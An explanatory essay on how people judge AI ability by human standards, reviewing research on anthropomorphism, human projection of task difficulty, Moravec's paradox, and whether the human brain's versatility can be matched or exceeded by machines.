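# Do people judge AI intelligence by human standards, and is the human brain's versatility a limit for machines?

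## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes a thinking person, and people have measured its progress against themselves from the start. AI can do poorly at tasks most people find easy, even when it does well at tasks they find hard. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that Google's system Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's strongest school mathematicians. The system worked in ordinary language within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours. The report also includes results from ClockBench, a test in which people read the time correctly from 90.1% of the clock faces and the best AI model from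 50.1%.

We can assume that a teenager with an Olympiad medal can tell the time, but with a machine we have to check. The first question is whether people, including experts, judge an AI's intelligence as if it were a human mind, and how far that misleads them. The second is whether the human brain, which can read a clock, do some mathematics, tie shoelaces and follow a joke, is still the most versatile computing system there is, and whether any argument or measurement shows that machines cannot be more versatile.

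### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of the argument today concerns large language models (LLMs). Developers train these AI systems on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Predicting text can amount to solving a problem. For example, Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, writes each solution of a sliding-tile puzzle as a sentence that gives the starting board and then the moves. A model trained on these sentences chooses a move whenever it predicts the next symbol.

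A benchmark, such as ClockBench, is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, remembers and may do, including whether the model can keep notes or hand a calculation to another program. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle-like games, but the same model scores much lower in a plainer harness.

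### How people misjudge a machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as thought, feeling or intention, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how little it takes to trigger this tendency. Viewers of an old animation saw triangles and circles pursue and escape one another, and users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with empathy because of superficial cues. LLMs trigger the tendency much more strongly, because until recently only people could talk sensibly about whatever came up. Descartes held that a machine might utter particular words on cue but could never arrange them to suit indefinitely varied circumstances, and he took that versatility as the outward sign of reason.

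Knowing how a machine works does little to stop people from attributing human traits to it. Scott Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, describes in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) the joy he felt as a small network learned binary addition. He rebuilt its arithmetic step by step in a spreadsheet, yet he felt the same wonder two years later when he showed the code to students. Years of writing equation solvers had never made him feel that way. This doesn't prove that every such attribution is false, but when the trait is missing, fluent talk leads people to overrate the machine.

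Human projection is narrower and concerns performance rather than inner life. It means predicting an AI's performance from what predicts human performance, for instance by assuming that what is hard for people is hard for the AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) explains that people expect the chance of success to rise with ability and fall with the difficulty of the task. They therefore treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence of low ability. The assumption about ability and difficulty is sensible for judging people, and models for scoring standardised tests rest on it too. It fails when people apply the human scale of difficulty to an AI for which different tasks are hard. ChatGPT passed an operations-management exam from the Wharton business school but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". People who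 have heard about only one of these results will either trust it with too much, if they heard about the exam, or avoid using it for work it could do well.

Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed publicly in November 2026 about whether superintelligence had arrived. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, and credited the company's model Claude with the crucial steps. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Musk took this to show that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that fully autonomous driving still does not exist, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk inferred general ability from one very hard success, while LeCun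 argued against it from a failure at something people find easy. LeCun's remark can also be read as a point about the word "superintelligent", which a system that cannot drive may not deserve even if it can prove very hard theorems.

The proof was also still unsettled when they argued. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (Eisenstadt and Metz, 2026) quotes an MIT scientist who had run the computer check himself and had seen at least three other mathematicians' verifications. But the checking software, Lean, confirms only that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. Reviewers still had to make sure that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

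Anthropomorphism can also make people underrate a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that presenting a system as human-like increases trust in it but also strengthens projection, so users overreact when it fails in a way no person would.

Anthropocentric bias only leads people to underestimate non-human systems. It means denying that a system has an ability because it does not show the ability in the human way or under conditions that suit humans. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms. One, "auxiliary oversight", is taking a failure as proof that the ability is missing when something else in the test caused the failure. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training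 and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better.

The other form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is discounting a machine's success because the machine used a different method from humans. In the case of addition, Millière and Rathkopf count a general method as competence even if no human adds that way, but not a giant table of memorised sums, which is useless for any sum outside the table.

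### Moravec's paradox

Engineers noticed this mismatch long before language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, while it is "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's paradox generalizes this to say that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, choosing moves is easier for a robot built to beat a grandmaster than physically moving the pieces. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) finds that the pattern still holds, since AI passes medical licensing exams and writes software while the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner.

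Moravec's explanation was evolution. Natural selection has had about a billion years to refine sensing and moving, so people do both without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, it feels hard because humans have not mastered it yet, and engineers should expect the oldest skills to be the hardest to copy. This explains walking better than it explains reading clocks or counting the letters in words, which are recent skills that AI models have also had trouble with. Clock reading at least relies on eyesight, which is ancient, but letter-counting hardly relies on any ancient skill. The age of a skill therefore cannot be the whole reason why an easy task is hard for a machine.

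In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the explanation altogether. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains such as chess, where somebody can write down all the rules. Reasoning about law or science takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines according to the paradox. Computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) brought a breakthrough around 2012.

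Narayanan also wrote, in January 2026, that open-ended reasoning in fields like scientific research was still very much unsolved. Later results in mathematics count somewhat against that claim. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) discussed ten major problems that OpenAI said it had solved. Gowers still did not think LLMs were better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would lead to a flood of results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. By October, Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred more open problems. But as Mint points out, answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. Mathematics is therefore about as closed as a domain gets, and success in it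 is weak evidence about how well models will do in law.

### Versatility and proficiency

Versatility is the breadth of different tasks a system can handle. Proficiency is how well it does any one of them, and most achievements that make headlines show proficiency. Chess programs, for example, excel at one task and now play far above Magnus Carlsen, the best-known human champion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that such programs are not particularly difficult to write. The paper argues that humans are specialists too, since they are poor at chess and cannot echolocate as some animals do. LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagree about whether human intelligence is general at all.

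LLMs are broad but have what researchers call a jagged profile: they are very strong on some tasks and very weak on others that humans find no harder. This makes it hard to count the tasks they can do. For example, if a model reads half of all clock faces correctly, whether it counts as able to read clocks depends on the pass mark.

Even with the pass mark fixed, "versatile" can mean three things. A system's present range is the tasks it can do now. Its learnable range is the tasks it could learn to do with realistic amounts of time, data and energy. Its range in principle is what it could do with unlimited time and memory. Four familiar systems show how much a system's versatility depends on which sense is used.

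| System | Present range | Learnable range | Range in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator (not programmable) | A handful of arithmetic operations | Nothing more | The same operations on longer numbers |
| Chess program that learns by playing itself | One game | Other board games, after retraining | Those games, played perfectly |
| Language model | A great many tasks in text and code | More such tasks, with further training | Any computation, if it can write and reread notes without limit |
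| Person | Physical, social and mental tasks, plus a trade or two | New trades, languages and sports | Any computation, with unlimited paper and patience |

The calculator has a slightly wider present range than the chess program, but the chess program has a wider learnable range because the calculator cannot learn at all. The ranking of a person and a language model also changes, depending on which tasks are listed. The model covers more fields and languages than any one person on a list of written tasks, but the person does better if the list includes cooking and plumbing. The person probably has the wider learnable range, at least where hands are involved, though the margin depends on what counts as training. One reader replied to LeCun that his 17-year-old driver had already had 17 years of training.

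In principle, people and machines can carry out the same computations. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and a person following written rules with pencil and paper meets that description. A language model cannot do this in a single pass through its network. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that a single pass cannot solve many step-by-step problems, and that each further step of written output extends what the model can compute.

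### "Most versatile today", "cannot match" and "cannot exceed"

People often treat three claims as one: that the brain is the most versatile system today, that machines cannot match it, and that machines cannot exceed it. The first is about existing machines, so tests can support or refute it, and the answer may soon change. When ClockBench was new, its top score was 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*; the figure in the Stanford survey is nearly four times that.

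The claim that machines "cannot" do something covers every machine that anyone could ever build. A single working counterexample would refute it, but no number of failed tests can establish it, because the next machine may pass. Establishing it would take an argument about what machines are, or a measurement of something in the brain that no machine could have.

If machines cannot match the brain, they cannot exceed it either, but they might match it without being able to exceed it. This is true of the range of computations possible in principle if a patient person with endless paper is a universal computer, because no other computer can carry out a computation that this person could not. That limit is much weaker than it sounds, since a machine could still do more than any person can now and learn more in a year.

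### Who picks the tasks

Someone has to choose a list of tasks before anyone can count how many a system handles, and so far humans have made that choice. The psychology of judging AI therefore affects the comparison of brains and machines.

Narayanan's main complaint about Moravec's paradox is that it has not been tested on a sample of all tasks. A proper test would plot each task's difficulty for people against its difficulty for AI. Instead, researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are those that one side does well and the other badly, so the paradox is bound to look true. Narayanan does not offer such a sample either, so the overall pattern is unknown. But human projection can mislead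 even if there is no overall pattern, because a few tasks like the clocks are enough.

Versatility has the same weakness, because the result depends on whether the tasks come from ordinary human life, which favours people, or from work computers already do, which favours machines. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, include the use of benchmarks originally meant for humans among the assumptions that researchers should challenge. One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) builds a human standard into the goal by requiring the versatility of a well-educated adult. The standard also changes over time. Hawley quotes a folk definition of AI as a computer doing "what we used to think only a human could do", under which a task stops counting once machines do it routinely.

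One reply is that there is no other standard, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking in language and LLMs learn from what humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities. They would use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, and leave open that a machine may have an ability in a form no human shares.

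## Experiments on how people predict what an AI can do

Anyone who gives work to an AI has to guess how well it will do on tasks they have never seen it try. Human projection is the claim that people base this guess on what humans find difficult. To test this, researchers ask people how likely an AI is to pass particular tasks, check whether the answers match human difficulty, and compare both with the AI's actual results. Dreyfuss and Raux, two researchers at Harvard, ran three experiments on projection in 2023 and 2024, starting from a model of how people judge each other.

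### The ability model

In the model, whoever does the task (the "agent") has a single level of ability. The observer doesn't know this level but does know how difficult each task is. Success on a hard task and failure on an easy one reveal the most about ability. This is because the model assumes that as tasks get harder, a weak agent's chance of success falls by a larger proportion than a strong agent's, and that as tasks get easier, a strong agent's chance of failure falls by a larger proportion than a weak agent's.

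In an invented example, a strong agent passes an easy task with probability 0.95 and a hard task with probability 0.50, while a weak agent passes them with probabilities 0.60 and 0.10. An observer starts out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. The agent then fails the easy task, which a strong agent would do with probability 0.05 and a weak agent with probability 0.40. The probability that the agent is strong falls from 0.50 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. The same calculation gives the probability after any other result.

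| What the observer sees | Chance if the agent is strong | Chance if the agent is weak | Probability of "strong" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy task | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Fails the easy task | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Passes the hard task | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Fails the hard task | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

When the agent fails an easy task, the observer also expects it to do worse on other tasks, because the observer only keeps track of ability. The observer initially gives the agent a 0.30 chance of passing a hard task. After the easy failure, this drops to 0.14, even though the agent has not tried a hard task yet.

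An observer who applies the same numbers to an AI will misjudge it if the tasks that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for humans. Suppose, in another invented example, that a strong AI passes 80% of tasks and a weak one 40%, whether humans find the tasks easy or hard. Any failure should then lower the probability that the AI is strong from 0.50 to 0.25. An observer who used the human numbers would lower it to 0.11 after a failure on an easy task, which is too low, and only to 0.36 after a failure on a hard one, which is too high.

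People can make this mistake to different degrees. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty,

where λ lies between 0 (no projection) and 1 (full projection). They derive the formula from the idea that people have a vague sense of what an AI finds hard and fill in the rest from what they know about humans. The vaguer that sense is, the larger λ becomes. Nothing in the formula is specific to AI. For example, a native speaker may hear a foreigner make a "basic" grammar mistake and wrongly take it as a sign of poor education.

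### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

For the first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Adults recruited online tried to solve them, and the share who got a problem wrong served as its human difficulty. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT then answered each problem once. It got 82% right, against 67% for the adults, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Newer models have surpassed that score, but the flat failure rate allowed a clean test, because anyone who expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find harder would be wrong.

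Participants solved ten problems and then stated the chance that another solver had answered each one correctly. The other solver was a randomly chosen person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

For each extra percentage point of adults who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of solving it by 0.65 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance by 0.32 points. The actual drop in ChatGPT's success rate was about zero. Participants gave ChatGPT a chance of about 90% on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

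The slope for ChatGPT is about half the slope for people, which suggests that projection is partial. But people might project fully and believe that ChatGPT is better at mathematics than most humans, since a very able agent's chance of success falls less on hard problems. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people. Their slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone who gives high chances of success on average has little room for a steep slope. On either explanation, participants thought that how hard a problem is for humans affected ChatGPT's performance, when it did not.

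In another part of the experiment, participants predicted how an agent would do on a hard problem, learned whether it had passed or failed a different problem, and then predicted again. As the ability model implies, a success raised their predictions more if the other problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The effect of difficulty was larger after a success. Based on the estimated slopes for ChatGPT, an 80-point difference in human difficulty changed predictions by about 13 points after a success but only about 6 after a failure. One possible reason is that people also reason directly from one task to similar tasks, so they may learn little about a hard problem from a failure on an easy one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that successes on hard problems impress people than that failures on easy ones put them off.

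### Deciding what to hand over

People act on these predictions when they decide which work to give to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a manager who can assign easy and hard tasks to people or to an AI. They prove that a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will, in the long run, use it for everything or for nothing. Suppose the AI is better than people at the hard tasks but worse at the easy ones. The manager sees it do well on hard tasks and concludes that it is more able than people, and so must be better at the easy tasks too. Using the AI only for hard tasks would be best, but the manager never settles on that. Not using the AI at all can always persist, because a manager who never uses it never sees evidence that it works. If the technology improves over time, the manager adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

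In the delegation experiment, participants saw 60 mathematics problems and assigned each one to a person or an AI, learning each time whether the problem was solved. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants chose whether a person or the AI would do ten more problems of each kind.

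Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others met it as a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to give the high-school problems to the AI and the grade-school problems to people, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

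These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black-box group also chose full adoption less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Many participants in that round seem to have misjudged which problems were harder for people, so the researchers added the school levels in the later round. The black-box description also made people less confident in the AI from the start, which would reduce full adoption even without any change in projection. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for these initial expectations.

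More than half of the Morgan group made a choice that someone who projected fully would never settle on, which is another sign that projection is partial. On the final 20 problems, the best choice would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. Giving everything to the AI would therefore lose only 1.2 correct answers, compared with 4.3 for refusing to use it.

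The manager assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do, and that a single level of ability covers all of them. Either assumption can be wrong while the other is right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) addresses the second. It used item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, to infer how participants pictured themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI that was good at one kind of task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. Someone who expects uniform ability will misjudge a machine that is much better at some tasks than others, even if they know which tasks are generally hard for machines.

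### Mistakes that no person would make

The evidence that odd failures put people off is stronger outside the mathematics experiments. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with ParentData, a website with advice on pregnancy and parenting, whose chatbot Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers. When Dewey fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. If someone asks which car seat brand to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake, because both questions are about car seats.

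The researchers collected pairs of real mistakes that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful exchanges followed by two mistakes. Half the parents saw the more reasonable mistakes, and half saw the less reasonable ones. Among parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, estimates of the accuracy of the chatbot, Dewey, fell 80% further than among the others, and trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. That is roughly 6 people against 15, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

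The parents who gave up on Dewey probably underrated it, since users rate most of its answers as very useful. Dewey also measures the similarity of two texts differently from a human, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a mistake can therefore look absurd to a person without meaning that Dewey is bad at its job. But a strange mistake could be a sign of poor matching software. To rule this out, someone would have to compare several chatbots to see whether the ones that make stranger mistakes are also less accurate.

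### What people infer from a single answer

The ability model assumes a particular way of reasoning from one task to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this reasoning without assuming its form in advance. Their term "human generalisation function" refers to what a person believes about a model's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. Survey participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law, literature and logic.

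For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives them no information about arithmetic ability. When people did change their estimates, the changes were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey responses. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the earlier answer was correct was right about 60% of the time.

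Some of the patterns seem to fit the ability model. BERT's predictions suggest that a model's failure on a basic question about colour makes people doubt it on complex chemistry, while a success on the basic question changes their expectations little. The ability model can also explain why a model's answer to a sitcom question doesn't affect people's predictions about arithmetic, if people think different fields require different abilities. Dreyfuss and Raux make this point, and note that people see mathematics as closer to physics than to literature.

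These habits can make a stronger model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to use it only for arithmetic, so it never makes a mistake. The same user sees the second model solve advanced problems, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and uses it for single-variable calculus as well. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong. It still gives more correct answers in total, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

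The researchers then scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched what each model got right and wrong. For users who rely on a model whenever success seems more likely than failure, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). But for users who rely on a model only if they are 99% sure it will succeed, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379).

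The reversal is small, and it rests on BERT's estimates of what people would believe for 500 sampled pairs of questions. For the cautious user, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, but the researchers also divide each model's score by the total weight of its right and wrong answers, so making fewer mistakes barely raises the score. The figures show that people were slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, but not that GPT-4 did more harm.

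The arithmetic example has real counterparts. After seeing Llama 2, a Meta model, work out a quantity in economics, people became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. It also correctly answered a question about players swapping positions on a soccer team, then failed an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they got to know the models, and recommended collecting new examples over time. Their survey and the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux all date from 2024 or earlier. Someone who has used chatbots daily at work since then may well project human standards onto them less than participants who had barely tried one, or may have learned the weaknesses of a model that has since been replaced.

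### Projection onto people and onto algorithms

People also project onto each other, and more strongly than onto machines. They demand explanations from algorithms but not from judges, recruiters or doctors, who rarely explain their decisions either. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) attributes this to people's false belief that they understand how other humans decide.

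In one experiment, participants rated how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Other participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding. Their ratings were much lower, and most of the gap disappeared, with 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm. The same pattern appeared when participants rated their understanding of how humans or algorithms assess video interviews and read medical scans.

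The researchers then tested whether projection was the cause. They told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and told others that people find it very difficult. This changed how well participants thought they understood the task themselves. It also changed their false sense of understanding the judge, but not their false sense of understanding the algorithm. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for the judge and at 0.48 with their ratings for the algorithm. The lower correlation may not reflect projection, since some people give high ratings to everything.

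Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well people feel they understand a decision, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how well people expect an agent to perform, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable. But both found less projection onto machines than onto humans, and both reduced projection by making the target seem less like the person judging it. When Bonezzi and colleagues asked participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist, the false sense of understanding shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. The same exercise made no significant difference for an algorithm, which people already see as different from themselves. Unlike a risk-scoring algorithm, a chatbot may use "I" and apologise for its mistakes, which probably leads people to anthropomorphise it and project more onto it than onto any machine in these experiments.

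### Does human difficulty predict AI difficulty?

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection, or starting from what humans find hard, may be entirely rational because most users know very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on. A user who instead learned about each task separately would avoid some mistakes but would learn more slowly, and might miss good uses of AI in the meantime. Whether projection helps therefore depends on how closely the difficulty of tasks for AI matches their difficulty for humans. In the mathematics experiment the two were unrelated, but that experiment covered only one model and one set of school problems.

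Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the open BigScience project on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reworking texts. The additions ranged from one digit to a hundred, and the anagrams from three letters to twenty. The researchers checked against a separate study of people that their measures of difficulty matched what humans expect to be hard. Correct answers became clearly rarer as human difficulty rose, except for the BigScience models on addition. Someone who assumed that the models would do worse on tasks people find harder would have been right about the direction of the trend.

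The same person would still have misjudged the easiest tasks, because Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which the models were fully reliable. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Later models were also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. A user who checks only the hard answers would miss the mistakes on easy tasks.

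All of these models are now old. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues list dozens of examples in which later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still fail easy tasks. Since they picked the examples by hand, the list shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. Failures on easy tasks are hard to count because many of them turn out to be faults in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that when researchers removed wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions from well-known benchmarks, the average number of errors per model on one of them fell from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark, but the original scores had made the models look much worse at simple tasks than they were.

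The best recent measurement comes from *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with medical students on questions that are not freely available, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Students take one exam after their second year and another after their fifth. The researchers counted a text question as hard for students if at most 30% of them answered it correctly, and as hard for models if at least two of the leading models got it wrong.

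| | Second-year exam | Fifth-year exam |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 3,227 | 3,244 |
| Correlation between student and model difficulty | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Questions hard for students | 128 | 197 |
| Questions hard for leading models | 93 | 323 |
| Questions hard for both | 12 | 40 |

The correlations between student difficulty and model difficulty were positive but low. A correlation of 0 would mean that student difficulty doesn't predict model difficulty, and 1 would mean that both rank the questions in the same order. In the second-year exam, 4% of all questions were hard for students, compared with 13% of the questions that were hard for models. Models are therefore more likely to struggle with a question if students do, but most of their mistakes will be on questions that students don't find hard. On average, students correctly answered 56% of the questions that were hard for models.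 The correlation may also be low partly because the best models make so few mistakes that there is little to predict.

Projecting human difficulty onto AI would have misled people most on the questions that students found hardest. In the second-year exam, students answered only 22% of these correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 99% correctly. In 2023, people who projected were too optimistic about ChatGPT on easy problems and too pessimistic on hard ones. Models now answer exam questions like these almost perfectly, which leaves little room to overrate them, so projection mostly makes people underrate them.

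In the second-year exam, students made 1.24 times as many errors on questions with images as on text questions, while the error rates of the three leading commercial models were 7 to 24 times as high on images. The models' ratios are so large partly because they made very few errors on text, but Claude Opus 4.6's score still fell from 99% on text to 83% on images. A teacher who knew only the students' results would expect images to make questions slightly harder, and would underestimate their effect on some of the models.

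How hard people find a task should be most useful for predicting AI performance where machines and people go wrong for related reasons. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, a 2024 paper, describes such a case. People reason better about logic problems when the content fits their knowledge of the world, and worse when the problem is abstract or the correct conclusion sounds false. The language models tested had the same weakness, and their confidence was related to how long people took to answer. The researchers suggest that this is fairly general among models that learn to predict human text. On the more complex problems in the study, however, the models made different mistakes from people.

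What people find difficult can be a poor guide to tasks that are hard for models because of how they handle spelling. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles. More than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed them 98% of the time. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to match more closely between models than between any model and people, though the two comparisons used different kinds of scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which language models marked short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well the models' marks matched the humans'. Human markers disagree when a question is ambiguous or the marking rules are vague, while models often make mistakes because of children's spelling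 or the way their software splits words into pieces. The researchers warn against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

Asking a model which tasks it finds hard does little to help predict what it can do. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam on a scale from 1 to 10, separately from answering them. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks, but among the rest they barely predicted which ones the models would get right. A user would learn more about whether a model can do a particular job by giving it several examples of that job and checking all the answers, even for examples that seem too easy to need checking.

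## Experiments and surveys on seeing AI as human-like

A person can judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans without believing that the AI has a mind. Psychologists usually study anthropomorphism itself by changing a machine or its description and asking people to rate the machine.

These ratings can be about intelligence, mind or trust. Research on mind perception also divides mind into agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (pain, pleasure, hunger). Freire and colleagues point out that crediting a system with agency does not mean crediting it with experience. Chess players may say that a program is planning a trap, but few worry that losing will cause it pain. An experiment may therefore change one of these ratings without changing the others.

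### The three-factor theory

People see human traits in some things but not others, and the same person does it more on some days than others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains this with three factors: knowledge of humans, the wish to predict how things will behave, and the wish for company.

People know a lot about humans, especially themselves, so this knowledge comes to mind most easily when they try to understand unfamiliar things that seem to act. The more a thing resembles a person, the more easily that knowledge comes to mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 framework for research on robots, lists voice, gestures and apparent membership of one's own group among the resemblances that have this effect.

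The other two factors are motives that make people rely more on the template. People want to understand and predict what is around them, and treating a thing as if it had intentions is a quick way to do so. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) report five studies in which people anthropomorphised more when something seemed unpredictable or when they had more to gain from predicting it. People also want company, and those who lack it should be quicker to find it in things that aren't human.

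A chatbot should bring out all three. It resembles a person in holding a conversation, even without a face. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted the human-like features of ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds, including apologies, sympathy and phrases such as "I think". They chose many of the replies for these features or wrote prompts to elicit them, so the list shows the variety of cues but not how often users meet them. A chatbot is also hard to predict, because it may answer the same question differently on another day. On this theory, a user who depends on its answers should anthropomorphise it more than one who is only playing with it, and a lonely user more than one who has recently spent time with friends.

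The theory also implies that anthropomorphism can fade. If people use their knowledge of humans because nothing better comes to mind, they should use it less once they learn what the machine is like.

### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people treat computers socially without believing that computers are people, a theory that became known as "computers are social actors". *Talking body*, a study of voices and bodies for artificial agents, reviews several findings, including that people thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

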